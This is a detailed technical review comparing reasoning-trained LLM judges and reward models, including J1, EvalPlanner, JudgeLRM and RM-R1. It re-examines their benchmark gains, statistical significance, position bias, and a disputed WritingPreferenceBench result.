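A stricter reward gives the judge 1 only if its verdict is correct in both orders, so a judge that always picks the first response gets no reward. Whitehouse and colleagues tested this consistency reward in a separate version of the 8B judge. The main models also train on both orders but get a reward for each correct verdict. Subtracting points for wrong verdicts, or adding points for correct formatting, slightly lowered the 8B judge's average score.

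The judge is prompted to set out its criteria, compare the responses and, where useful, write its own reference answer. Most versions of the judge settled at about 500 tokens of reasoning per pair, which is short compared with R1's reasoning.

J1 also has a pointwise version, which reads one response at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. The training data don't include scores, only labels showing which response in each pair is better. So during training, the judge scores the two responses separately and receives a reward when the preferred one gets the higher score.

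A pointwise judge scores each response separately, so the order of the responses can't affect its verdict, but it can give both the same score. On PPE Correctness, the 70B pointwise judge gave the correct response a higher score in 65.0% of pairs and tied in 13.7%. The pairwise judge was right in both orders in 61.2% of pairs and changed its verdict with the order in 21.9%. If each tie counts as half right, the pointwise judge scores about 71.9%, close to the pairwise judge's average of 72.6% over the two orders. The pointwise judge is therefore more consistent, but not clearly better at identifying the correct response.

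### Large gains on RewardBench, almost none on human votes

The 70B judge started as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The last column of the table shows the smallest change that would be statistically significant if the two scores were independent.

| Test | Llama 70B | J1-70B | Change | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench Chat | 96.9 | 96.1 | −0.8 | 2.7 |
| RewardBench Chat Hard | 77.4 | 90.1 | +12.7 | 4.7 |
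| RewardBench Safety | 77.6 | 91.9 | +14.3 | 3.6 |
| RewardBench Reasoning | 89.6 | 94.9 | +5.3 | 1.9 |
| PPE Preference | 65.9 | 66.3 | +0.4 | 1.3 |
| PPE Correctness | 65.7 | 72.9 | +7.2 | 1.1 |

The true threshold for PPE Correctness is higher than 1.1 points, because the benchmark has five pairs per prompt and a judge's errors on them are probably correlated. Even if the five pairs carried no more information than one, the threshold would be no higher than 2.5 points.

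Four of the six changes are therefore far larger than chance would produce. The exceptions are the changes on ordinary chat and on human votes. RewardBench Chat had almost no room for improvement, and its drop amounts to about three pairs.

PPE Preference is more informative. Its 10,200 pairs are enough to detect a gain of about one point, and J1 could have scored higher, since DeepSeek-BTRM-27B, a scalar model that writes no reasoning, predicts the same user votes 2 points better. On correctness, which tests whether a judge can find the wrong answer, the scalar model scores 66.7, about 6 points below J1.

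The same thing happened when Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge from a different model, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, this time on pairwise and pointwise judging together. Its score on PPE Correctness rose from 66.5 to 76.8. They don't report its score on the votes separately, but its overall PPE score, 71.8, is the average of the two halves, so its score on the votes must be about 66.8. The same calculation for Qwen3-32B gives between 66.5 and 66.9, depending on which published figures one uses, so there was essentially no gain on the votes.

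On PPE Correctness, J1-70B improved most in math, by 12.9 points, although only about a fifth of its training pairs were math. Math may have improved most partly because PPE takes its math questions from the MATH dataset, which also supplied J1's math training prompts. J1-70B also gained 6.9 points on general exam questions, 6.4 on code, 5.0 on following explicit constraints and 4.7 on graduate-level science, even though its training set had no separate collection of code or science problems.

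These results fit the claim that a judge gets better at whatever its developers reward, if the reward is characterized by how the responses differ rather than by the prompt's topic. J1 trained mostly on chat prompts, but it was rewarded for finding definite faults. It became better at finding such faults in many subjects but no better at predicting which answer a user would choose.

### Why the 8B judge improves on votes

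The 8B judge does improve on human votes, from 56.4% to 60.3%. This 3.9-point gain is well above the roughly 1.4 points needed for significance, and it is nearly as large as the judge's 4.5-point gain on correctness, from 54.7% to 59.2%.

DeepSeek's distilled 8B Llama had a similar gain. It scores 59.4% on the votes without any training as a judge, and the 0.9-point gap between it and J1-8B could be chance. Judge training and distillation brought the same small model to about the same score, perhaps because both made it choose by position less often. J1's training directly targets this position bias, and J1-8B's score on JudgeBench, which requires a correct verdict in both orders, rose from 32.3% to 42.0%. Llama-3.3-70B, with no training as a judge, predicts the votes 5.6 points better than J1-8B.

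EvalPlanner's results show that position bias can't be the full explanation. Its 8B version trained on the same kind of pairs, also in both orders, but with an older method instead of reinforcement learning. By the same calculation from the combined PPE score, it gets about 55.8% of the votes right, no better than the original Llama. Its JudgeBench score didn't improve either, which fits the idea that position bias was the problem. But it gained 15 points on FollowBenchEval, which also requires correct verdicts in both orders.

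EvalPlanner-8B is also a reason to be cautious about RewardBench scores. Its overall score rose from 69.5% to 83.0%, but its accuracy on votes didn't rise at all, even though this small judge had plenty of room to improve on both.

### Half of Chat Hard resembles J1's training pairs

Chat Hard, where J1-70B gained 12.7 points, mostly tests whether judges notice that a response doesn't follow the instruction. Of its 456 pairs, 419 come from LLMBar, which Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built for that purpose in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. This weakens what looks like the best evidence that J1-70B improved on open-ended prompts. The table combines Zeng, Yu and colleagues' account with the counts from Lambert and colleagues.

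| Subset | Pairs | Where the rejected response comes from | Built like J1's chat pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbor | 134 | An answer to a similar instruction from the same dataset | Yes |
| GPTInst | 92 | ChatGPT's answer to a similar instruction written by GPT-4 | Yes |
| GPTOut | 47 | GPT-4's attempt at an attractive but unhelpful or incorrect answer | No |
| Manual | 46 | A trick response constructed by hand | Partly |
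| Natural | 100 | Existing preference data, edited until one response was objectively better | No |
| MT-Bench Hard | 37 | An answer rated 5 or 6, paired with one rated 7 or 8 | No |

GPTInst pairs are made in almost the same way as J1's chat pairs. A language model alters the instruction, and a model's answer to the altered version serves as the wrong response to the original. Neighbor pairs use a similar instruction from a dataset instead of a newly written one. Together the two subsets contain 226 pairs, half of Chat Hard.

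Across all of Chat Hard, Llama-3.3-70B gets about 103 pairs wrong and J1-70B about 45. That improvement of 58 pairs could have come entirely from those 226, but Whitehouse and colleagues report a single score for the split, so we can't tell how much of it did.

LLMBar's pairs are harder than J1's training pairs, though. For Neighbor, Zeng and colleagues had a weaker model write the right response and took the wrong one from a stronger model or a person, so the wrong one often reads better. They also collected eight verdicts on each candidate pair from judges based on ChatGPT, and discarded the pair if most were correct. J1's developers didn't select their pairs this way, so J1 could not have done so well on Chat Hard just by recognising easy mismatches.

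FollowBenchEval also suggests that J1-70B learned the general skill of comparing a response with the instruction, not just how to spot one type of synthetic pair. Both responses in each of the benchmark's pairs come from the same small model answering the same unaltered instruction, and one of them breaks a constraint. J1-70B's score rose from 52.2% to 69.3%, a gain well above the 9 points needed for significance.

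But the pairs that test this skill still have right answers. Zeng and colleagues edited or discarded pairs in which the label reflected only a personal preference. Expert annotators agreed with each other on 94% of LLMBar's pairs, compared with 66% and 63% on two earlier datasets of ordinary preferences. A higher score on Chat Hard is therefore weak evidence that a model is a better judge of pairs on which reasonable people disagree.

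One of J1's judgments shows how the training may affect its handling of such pairs. A user asks about protective equipment for arc flash, a dangerous electrical discharge, and wants an answer for qualified workers only. Both responses cover the requirements, but one adds that qualified workers should train others. J1 prefers the other response because it is more concise and sticks to the request. The choice is defensible, but a safety manager might well have wanted the extra advice. J1 treats the addition as a departure from the instruction, as a judge would if its training had mostly taught it to look for such departures.

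### J1 against DeepSeek-R1

An earlier version of the J1 paper said that J1-70B beats the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on non-verifiable prompts. This is true on RewardBench, where J1 has significant leads over R1 of 6.5 points on Chat Hard and 5.5 on Safety, though its 0.8-point lead on Chat is not significant. R1 leads by 2.5 points on Reasoning, so on this benchmark J1 seems to be the better judge of chat and R1 the better judge of math and code.

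On human votes, however, R1 scores 68.0% and J1-70B scores 66.3%, a 1.7-point gap that exceeds the 1.3 points needed for significance. Whether J1 beats R1 on non-verifiable prompts therefore depends on what "non-verifiable" means. J1 is better at detecting when a response has ignored the instruction or complied when it should have refused, while R1 is better at predicting which response a user will prefer. R1's size or preference-based rewards may explain its advantage on human votes.

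J1 also had an advantage on RewardBench. During training, developers save many versions of a model and must choose one to keep, and Whitehouse and colleagues chose the one with the best overall score on RewardBench. This tends to inflate the final score on that benchmark, though probably by much less than 5 or 6 points. R1's developers had no such opportunity. On the four other benchmarks, none of which influenced the choice, R1 leads J1-70B every time:

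| Benchmark | J1-70B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| PPE, average of both halves | 69.6 | 72.3 |
| RM-Bench | 82.7 | 88.6 |
| JudgeBench | 60.0 | 68.9 |
| FollowBenchEval | 69.3 | 71.7 |

The FollowBenchEval gap is too small to mean much, but it makes J1's advantage in instruction following look less general than Chat Hard suggests.

In the abstract of the final version, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, Whitehouse and colleagues make the narrower claim that the judge trained from Qwen3-32B beats R1 and OpenAI's o3 on "some benchmarks". It beats both on RewardBench, RM-Bench and FollowBenchEval, but only R1 on JudgeBench. It trails both on PPE, the only one of the five benchmarks that includes human votes.

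Its deficit against R1 on PPE comes entirely from those votes, where R1 leads by about 1.2 points, just short of statistical significance. The two are level on correctness, at 76.8% for J1 and about 76.6% for R1. This judge also had a head start over J1-70B, because Qwen3-32B was already a reasoning model and scored above R1 on RewardBench before any J1 training.

### Training on math pairs alone

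Whitehouse and colleagues varied J1's reward, instructions and verdict format, but they always trained it on chat and math pairs together. For EvalPlanner, Saha and colleagues trained one judge on only math pairs and another on only chat pairs. Their result is some of the most useful evidence on whether training on math pairs improves other kinds of judging.

In EvalPlanner, the judge first writes an evaluation plan from the prompt alone, so it can't tailor the plan to a response it favours. The plan may include a full solution for a math problem or test cases for code. The judge then reads the two responses, follows the plan and gives a verdict.

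The starting model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, wrote five plans for each pair and carried out each plan eight times, four with the responses in each order, producing 40 judgments per pair. The developers fine-tuned the model on correct judgments and then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes correct judgments more likely and incorrect ones less likely. Unlike GRPO, which samples new judgments throughout training, DPO uses a fixed set.

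The table compares a judge trained on 2,500 MATH pairs with one trained on 2,500 WildChat pairs.

| 70B judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 97.2 | 70.2 | 82.8 | 86.0 |
| MATH pairs only | 98.6 | 79.8 | 90.1 | 93.4 |
| WildChat pairs only | 98.3 | 82.9 | 91.7 | 89.3 |

Training on math pairs alone raised Chat Hard by 9.6 points, about three-quarters of the gain from chat pairs. It raised Safety by 7.3 points, about four-fifths of the gain from chat pairs. Both increases are significant. Training on chat pairs also raised Reasoning by 3.3 points, a little under half the gain from math pairs.

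Saha and colleagues conclude that WildChat prompts help more with Chat Hard and MATH prompts help more with Reasoning. Only the difference on Reasoning is significant. The two judges differ by 4.1 points there, where about 2 would be enough for significance, and by 3.1 points on Chat Hard, where the difference would have to exceed 5.

This result is evidence against the strictest form of the narrow view, that math practice should help only where the judge can solve something. It also weakens the suspicion that J1's gain on Chat Hard came mainly from the similar construction of its training pairs, because the math-only judge improved by almost 10 points without ever training on a pair with an altered instruction. J1 had a different starting model and training method, so its gain may not have the same sources, but a large part of it may well have come from better general judging habits.

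One such habit is working out what a good response should contain before looking at the responses. For a prompt asking for a joke that mocks disabled people, EvalPlanner's plan lists criteria such as respect and then gives a reference answer, a polite refusal. Choosing between the two responses is then much like checking two solutions against a known answer. Practice on math could plausibly strengthen this habit, which would help on Safety and Chat Hard because prompts there often imply what the right response must do. It would help much less with the woman's request for advice.

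Another experiment suggests that the written reasoning matters. A version trained on the MATH pairs to give only a verdict, with no plan or explanation, averaged 86.2% on RewardBench, against 84.0% for the starting model. Fine-tuning on full judgments gave 86.8%. Adding DPO, which contrasts good judgments with bad ones, raised the average to 90.5% and accounted for most of the total gain.

Some of the improvement over the starting model may come from how the models were tested and selected. The starting model's scores come from a public leaderboard or an earlier paper, so it may have judged with different instructions. Saha and colleagues also used 150 WildChat pairs and 150 MATH pairs to help choose which saved version of EvalPlanner to keep. If they did the same in this experiment, chat pairs had a small influence even on the math-only judge. Neither problem affects the gain from adding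 DPO, which compares two of their own judges, but they report that gain only as an average over the four splits.

The experiment also differs from ordinary reasoning training because the math-only judge practised choosing between two solutions, whereas RLVR rewards a model for solving the problem itself. The judge's improvement shows that practice at judging math can help a model judge other things, but not that practice at solving math does. The results for RM-R1 suggest that practice at solving math helps little.

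Saha and colleagues also didn't test the two judges on human votes, the one measure on which J1-70B failed to improve. The closest available evidence comes from the full 70B EvalPlanner, which was trained from Llama-3.3 on both chat and math pairs. In the J1 paper's tests, it scored 70.2% on PPE Correctness, 4.5 points above its starting model. Its score on human votes, calculated from the combined figure, was about 65.6%, compared with 65.9% before training.

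## JudgeLRM: gains by how much reasoning a judgment needs

J1-70B and the 70B EvalPlanner got no better at predicting human votes. JudgeLRM, a pair of much smaller judges, did improve on a test with human labels, and its developers say it improved most where a judgment takes more reasoning. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, conclude that judging is "inherently a reasoning-intensive task". (Their first author isn't the Chen who led RM-R1.)

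JudgeLRM trained two ordinary chat models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on JudgeLM, a dataset of 100,000 examples in which GPT-4 scored two responses to the same prompt. The models were given no example reasoning to copy, and neither was specialised in math. The results therefore show how reinforcement learning on preference labels affects a judge, but not whether skill at solving math carries over to judging.

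### A reward for scoring like GPT-4

JudgeLRM writes out its reasoning and then scores each response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. Its reward is the sum of four parts.

| Part | Points |
|---|---|
| Format | +1 if the reasoning and scores are in the right places, −0.5 if a score is outside 1–10, −1 for severe errors |
| Ranking | +2 if the scores rank the two responses as GPT-4 did, −1.5 otherwise |
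| Closeness | +1 if both scores equal GPT-4's, +0.6 if the ranking is right and the scores are off by at most 2 points in total, 0 otherwise |
| Confidence | +0.2 if the ranking is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's, 0 otherwise |

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to get an ex-boyfriend back. The first response sympathises, explains that an AI can't give relationship advice, and suggests a friend or a counsellor. The second also declines to help, contradicts itself and drifts into advertisements for a dating site. GPT-4 gave them 8 and 4, and JudgeLRM-3B gave them 7 and 3. The judge gets 1 point for format and 2 for ranking. Each score is off by one, which makes 2 points in total and earns 0.6 for closeness. Both gaps are 4 points wide, which earns the 0.2 for confidence:

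$$r = 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.8$$

Scores of 8 and 4 would earn the maximum, 4.2. Scores of 6 and 3 would earn 3.0, and scores of 4 and 8, which reverse the ranking, would earn −0.5.

JudgeLRM, unlike RM-R1, keeps learning from pairs on which all its sampled judgments pick the right response, because its reward also depends on the exact scores. Suppose that, of the eight judgments it samples for a pair, four match the reference scores of 8 and 4 and the other four give 7 and 3. The mean reward is 4.0 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the exact matches get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. The advantages would be the same if the other four had reversed the ranking, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

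On easy pairs, then, the training pushes the judge towards GPT-4's exact scores about as hard as it pushes towards the right ranking on difficult pairs. Here it trains the judge to give an 8 to a polite refusal to discuss someone's relationship, a score that many people who ask that question would disagree with.

### Level with DeepSeek-R1 on human labels

The human labels come from PandaLM, a test of about 1,000 response pairs. Annotators marked each pair as a win for the first response, a win for the second or a tie. For the fine-tuned baseline in the table, Chen, Hu and colleagues trained the same Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct model to copy GPT-4's judgments from the JudgeLM data.

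| Judge | Agreement with people | F1 | F1 without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.96 | 59.81 | 74.48 |
| Fine-tuned baseline, 7B | 73.57 | 67.98 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.67 | 72.48 | 83.38 |
| JudgeLRM-3B | 77.68 | 72.12 | 82.66 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 78.28 | 75.05 | 83.47 |

Agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict matches the label. F1 combines precision P, how often the judge is right when it gives a certain verdict, with recall R, how many of the pairs with that label it finds:

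$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The published F1 appears to be an average over the three verdicts. If so, ties count for a third of it but make up only about 10% of the pairs.

That is how JudgeLRM-7B can beat R1 by 2.57 points on F1 (the paper's abstract says 2.79) even though R1 agrees with people slightly more often. Without the ties, the two are 0.09 points apart, which is less than one pair in 900. It would be fairer to say that JudgeLRM-7B matches R1 than that it outperforms R1, which is still impressive for a model with about a hundredth of the parameters.

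Most of the benefit of rewarding closeness and confidence also comes from ties. When Chen, Hu and colleagues removed both from the reward, F1 fell from 75.05 to 70.36, below R1's score. Without ties, what seems to be the same version of the judge lost only about one point.

Even with ties excluded, training raised the 7B model's agreement from 74.5% to 83.6%, and a gain of about 4 points would have been statistically significant. This looks better than J1-70B's result on human votes, but the tests differ a great deal. PandaLM's responses come from early small models such as LLaMA-7B and OPT-7B, and often one of the two responses being compared is visibly broken. A 7B judge also has more room to improve than a 70B one, and J1's 8B version improved on human votes too.

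Some of the gain probably comes from comparing the responses more carefully instead of choosing by position. When the two responses were swapped, the untrained model kept the same verdict on 77.1% of JudgeLM pairs, and JudgeLRM-7B did on 84.5%. The whole improvement came from less bias toward whichever response was shown first. JudgeLRM-7B favoured whichever was shown second about as often as the untrained model, in 10% of cases.

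Longer reasoning didn't help by itself. A bonus for reasoning over 120 tokens, with a penalty for reaching the length limit, left agreement unchanged at 78.28% and lowered F1 to 71.34.

JudgeLRM-7B also beats GPT-4, the model whose scores it learned from, by more than 13 F1 points on PandaLM. A student model can outperform its teacher if the teacher's errors partly cancel out over many examples. But Chen, Hu and colleagues took GPT-4's score of 61.80 from an earlier paper, so a worse prompt may explain the gap.

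The comparison with the fine-tuned baseline is cleaner because both judges share a starting model and a training set. JudgeLRM-7B's agreement is 1.7 points higher than the baseline's on GPT-4's labels and 4.7 points higher on human labels. The larger lead on human labels suggests that JudgeLRM learned something more general from reinforcement learning than GPT-4's judging patterns. But in the paper's example, the baseline gives its scores before explaining them, so the explanation can't affect the scores. JudgeLRM's advantage could therefore come from reinforcement learning, from reasoning before the verdict, or from both.

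### Two comparisons, two patterns

Chen, Hu and colleagues grouped 702 of PandaLM's pairs into five categories of apps, using PandaLM's record of which app inspired each prompt. They then had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how much reasoning ability it takes to judge each pair, and counted pairs rated 5 or higher as needing reasoning. The paper doesn't divide its results into chat, safety and math.

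The last two columns below give JudgeLRM-7B's gain in F1, first over the fine-tuned baseline and then over the untrained Qwen model.

| Category | Pairs | Need reasoning | Untrained | Fine-tuned | JudgeLRM-7B | Gain over fine-tuned | Gain over untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office productivity | 105 | 6.67% | 59.71 | 74.88 | 74.86 | −0.02 | +15.15 |
| Social and professional networking | 104 | 11.54% | 50.08 | 58.43 | 60.15 | +1.72 | +10.07 |
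| Search and information | 108 | 18.52% | 44.06 | 58.11 | 60.41 | +2.30 | +16.35 |
| Life utility | 190 | 24.21% | 57.15 | 60.75 | 65.01 | +4.26 | +7.86 |
| Entertainment and media | 195 | 28.72% | 56.95 | 62.52 | 67.01 | +4.49 | +10.06 |

The paper's main argument rests on the finding that the gain over the fine-tuned baseline rises with the share of judgments that need reasoning. In a straight-line fit to the five data points, the gain rises by 0.20 F1 points for each extra percentage point of such judgments (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit).

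The gain over the untrained model doesn't follow this pattern. It is larger in office productivity, where almost no judgments need reasoning, than in entertainment, where the largest share do. The best-fit line through these five points falls by 0.21 for each percentage point increase in that share, but the fit is poor (R² = 0.26). The paper at one point describes its rising line as a comparison with the untrained model, but the published scores produce that line only when the comparison is with the fine-tuned baseline.

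Both patterns can be true because they compare JudgeLRM with different baselines. The gain over the untrained model is the full effect of training, while the gain over the fine-tuned baseline is what reinforcement learning, with reasoning before the verdict, adds to copying GPT-4's judgments. Copying brought 15.17 points in office productivity but only 5.57 in entertainment, and across the categories its benefit falls by 0.41 points for each percentage point more of judgments that need reasoning. JudgeLRM offsets about half of that decline. The table therefore supports the claim that copying works less well where judgments need more reasoning and that reinforcement learning helps there, but not the stronger claim that JudgeLRM's training helps most where judgments need the most reasoning.

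Even the weaker claim is based on only five data points. If the categories differed only by chance, the gains would rise in exactly this order once in 120 times, which is some evidence for the claim. But each data point is very uncertain. With 105 pairs in a category, a difference between two judges' accuracies must be about 12 points to be significant if their scores are independent, or about 8 if their errors overlap as much as is typical. F1 is probably noisier still, since a category of that size would contain only about ten ties. The largest gain in the comparison with the baseline is 4.49 points. With this much noise, such a close fit to a straight line must be partly luck.

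Comparing averages across five categories is also an indirect way to study the question. The percentages correspond to 7, 12, 20, 46 and 56 pairs, so the model rated 141 of the 702 judgments as needing reasoning. Comparing the judges directly on those 141 pairs and on the other 561 would be far more informative. The count is also hard to reconcile with the idea that judging is inherently reasoning-intensive, since by the paper's own measure 80% of these judgments needed little reasoning.

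### Needing reasoning is not the same as being verifiable

The two examples of the ratings that Chen, Hu and colleagues give show that "needs reasoning" does not mean "has a checkable answer". If it did, the rising line would support the narrow view.

The first prompt is to solve x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0, and the two responses are x = 2 and x = 0. The rating is 3 out of 10, so this counts as a judgment that doesn't need reasoning. The second prompt is a request for study notes on the history of the USA. One response repeats the same vague sentences about a "tumultuous history", and the other lists fourteen dated events, from independence to the 21st Amendment. The rating is 7, because the judge has to assess clarity, specificity and relevance.

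The equation task is fully verifiable, and the study notes task is much closer to open-ended. The paper points out that judging a math answer may need no reasoning, while judging writing may need it. The ratings seem to measure how many things a judge must consider, whether or not the answer can be looked up or worked out.

The ratings may not measure even that very well. The model's explanation for the equation's low rating is that substituting the two values is straightforward and that x = 2 is correct. But substituting 2 gives 8 − 16 + 12 − 24 = −20, so x = 2 is wrong, and so is x = 0. The only real solution is 4. The model evidently failed to carry out the check it called easy. All three annotators gave the pair the label 0, which appears to mean a tie. The study notes are an easy choice for a person, and all three annotators preferred the list.

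JudgeLRM-7B's judgment of the study notes shows how the training can improve a judgment. The fine-tuned baseline identified the repetition but gave both responses a 5, while JudgeLRM gave the repetitive one a 2 and the list a 9. JudgeLRM cited the repetition and also corrected the country's founding date from 1775 to 1776. A single judgment on a writing task can therefore draw on both an assessment of quality and a factual check.

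The app categories mix the two kinds of task in the same way. "Life utility" covers Sudoku, weather and book reviews, as well as Wysa, a mental health chatbot. The app with the most clearly verifiable prompts, the math service Wolfram Alpha, is in none of the five categories. The paper lists its results separately, along with those for two apps that people use for writing:

| App | Pairs | Untrained | Fine-tuned | JudgeLRM-7B |
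|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfram Alpha | 35 | 16 right | 17 right | 21 right |
| Grammarly | 30 | 19 right | 22 right | 23 right |
| Gmail | 44 | 27 right | 31 right | 33 right |

Training a judge to copy GPT-4's judgments helped with writing but hardly at all with math, where JudgeLRM gained more. This would make sense if a judge needs to reason before its verdict when checking an answer. But JudgeLRM leads the baseline by only four pairs on Wolfram Alpha and two on Gmail, so this is only weak evidence.

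### Much weaker on other benchmarks

JudgeLM and PandaLM both consist largely of everyday instructions. The evidence on whether JudgeLRM's skill extends further comes from the RM-R1 paper, where Chen, Li and colleagues list its scores on the benchmarks they used for their own judges. They don't give JudgeLRM's size, but it is presumably the 7B version. RM-R1's 7B instruct judge is a good comparison because it started from the same Qwen model. The R1 scores come from Whitehouse and colleagues.

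| Test | JudgeLRM | RM-R1 7B, instruct | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench Chat | 92.9 | 94.1 | 95.3 |
| RewardBench Chat Hard | 56.4 | 74.6 | 83.6 |
| RewardBench Safety | 78.2 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| RewardBench Reasoning | 73.6 | 86.7 | 97.4 |
| RM-Bench Chat | 59.9 | 66.6 | – |
| RMB, overall | 0.531 | 0.664 | – |

JudgeLRM loses its parity with R1 when tested on new material. The two remain close on ordinary chat, but R1 leads by 27 points on Chat Hard, where JudgeLRM does only a little better than guessing, and by 24 points on math and code.

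The low Reasoning score seems inconsistent with the paper's thesis. If JudgeLRM were especially good at judgments that take reasoning, it should be good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. The reasoning used to judge study notes may have little in common with the reasoning used to check a solution. A judge can weigh the notes' clarity and relevance without solving anything, and training on GPT-4's scores for everyday instructions would give it little practice at solving problems.

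RMB is the most useful test of generalisation because its labels, like those JudgeLRM trained on, come from GPT-4. A judge that had learned GPT-4's taste should do well. JudgeLRM agreed with GPT-4 on 83.7% of the test pairs from JudgeLM, but chose the labelled response in only 69.9% of RMB's helpfulness pairs, even though it could have got half of these right by guessing. RM-R1's 7B instruct judge gets 74.0%, and the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gets 67.5%. The taste JudgeLRM learned therefore seems to depend heavily on the kind of prompt and response it practised on. (The overall RMB score is lower than these percentages because half of it comes from a harder task, in which the judge must prefer the best response to every one of several others.)

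These outside scores may understate JudgeLRM's ability. It scores the two responses separately and can give them the same number, but every pair in these benchmarks has a winner, so its results would be lower if Chen, Li and colleagues counted ties as errors. They also don't list Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without this training, so we can't tell whether the training raised or lowered its scores. The nearest substitute is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. JudgeLRM beats it by 7.4 points on Chat and 7.9 on Chat Hard, both significant, but only by 2.6 on Safety and 1.5 on Reasoning, which could be chance. That would fit training mostly on everyday requests, but the two models come from different families and Qwen may have started out ahead.

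RM-R1's instruct judge, built on the same 7B model, does considerably better than JudgeLRM. It leads by 18.2 points on Chat Hard, 13.1 on Reasoning and 7.0 on Safety, and only its 1.2-point lead on Chat is too small to be significant. Both judges were trained with GRPO on preference labels, but RM-R1 was also trained on math, code and safety pairs and on judgments written by Claude and o3. Its wider range of strengths therefore probably comes from this extra data rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

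In *J4R*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues also train judges with reinforcement learning. They start from the premise that judges excel in relatively simple domains such as chat quality and struggle when responses contain more challenging content. JudgeLRM's scores of 92.9% on Chat and 73.6% on Reasoning fit that premise. But on RM-Bench, where the wrong chat response contains a planted factual error, it scores 59.9% on both chat and math. Chat is easy to judge when one response is much worse than the other, and JudgeLRM loses most of its advantage when the fault is harder to see.

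## Judging creative writing, where no answer is correct

Most of the chat tests so far contained something a judge could check, such as a planted error or an ignored instruction. Creative writing has much less to check. A judge comparing two competent poems written for the same prompt mostly has to predict which one readers would like more. Reasoning training should therefore hardly help here if the narrow view is right, but should help if the broad view is right.

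The best-known result, from *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026), seems to favour the broad view, but the paper's full tables give a very different impression. The paper introduced WritingPreferenceBench, a set of 1,800 pairs of texts. A judge that reasons before its verdict scored 81.8% on it, while the scalar reward models averaged 52.7%.

### How WritingPreferenceBench filters out errors

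Two creative writing instructors drafted short outlines of writing prompts, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded them. One prompt asks for a poem about the old refrigerator in a grandmother's kitchen, which no longer cools and now serves as a cupboard. Twenty language models then wrote five responses to each prompt. An automated screen removed about 15% of the responses for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt.

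Eleven trained annotators, four for English and seven for Chinese, scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3. A 3 means publishable and original, a 2 means competent but predictable, and a 1 means formulaic or awkward. Ying and colleagues kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too far apart. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese ones in eight genres, including product manuals and cover letters as well as fiction and poetry.

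The paper describes the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts cause much of that difference (the medians are 962 and 792), but a judge could still score higher by favoring longer texts.

Some of the rejected texts also have visible faults. If the annotators' scores are whole numbers, the published averages and standard deviations imply that about a third of the rejected English texts and about two-thirds of the rejected Chinese texts scored 1. The scoring guide lists rigid templates, misplaced technical words and answers in the wrong language as faults at that level. Annotators also considered whether a text met every explicit constraint. The refrigerator poem, for instance, has to begin with the appliance's sound, smell and appearance, which a judge can check. Even so, this benchmark gives a judge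 less to check than any other discussed so far.

### One judge accounts for the 81.8%

The table shows the accuracy of all seven reward models. The three generative ones are RM-R1 judges, trained on preference pairs that were mostly math and code.

| Reward model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8 | 53.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1 | 52.0 |
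| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8 | 51.2 |
| RM-R1 7B, distilled | Generative | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1 14B, distilled | Generative | 62.5 | 62.6 |
| RM-R1 7B, instruct | Generative | 81.8 | 73.3 |

The 81.8% is the English score of a single judge, the 7B RM-R1 that started from an ordinary chat model. The headline compares this best result with the average of four scalar models over both languages. The three RM-R1 judges average 64.6% over both languages. Without the top judge, the average is 58.1%, only about 5 points above the scalar models. In English, the best scalar model does as well as the 14B RM-R1 judge.

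All three RM-R1 judges write out their reasoning and trained on the same kind of preference pairs, so neither can explain why one of them is so far ahead. The judge with the high score is also the one that didn't start from a reasoning model. Its 7B sibling, which did, scores 25 points lower in English. If these figures were right, they would suggest that starting from a model trained on long math and code reasoning is a serious handicap for judging prose. (The sibling's math-specialist base may also play a part.)

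But the 81.8% may well be wrong. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested the same 7B instruct judge on WritingPreferenceBench and got 59.8%. This is lower than both the English and Chinese scores in the original paper, so a different mix of languages can't explain the gap, and there are too many pairs for chance to explain it. Their own judge, which writes a rubric before comparing the texts, had the highest overall score in their comparison, 63.2%.

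Xu, Liu and colleagues may have run the RM-R1 judge under less favourable conditions than its developers did. They report 83.0% on RewardBench Chat, compared with the developers' 94.1%. But their figures for Chat Hard and RM-Bench Chat are only 4.6 and 2.4 points lower than the developers', so a loss of 14 to 22 points on writing would be unusually large.

The original paper also contradicts itself. Its discussion gives the top bilingual reward model's accuracy as 62.5%, which is the 14B judge's score. That judge could rank first only if the 7B instruct judge did worse. The English results for AceMath, a 7B reward model for math, and Skywork's 27B model are identical in seven of the eight genres, which is almost certainly a copying error. The result is therefore not evidence for either reasoning or preference training. It is one unusual score that another group could not reproduce, and most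 of the other reward models in the table score between 47% and 63%.

### Genre scores based on eleven pairs

Ying and colleagues also stress that accuracy varies by genre, ranging from 18.2% to 81.8% among the scalar models. They conclude that the models learn brittle rules for each genre instead of general principles of good writing.

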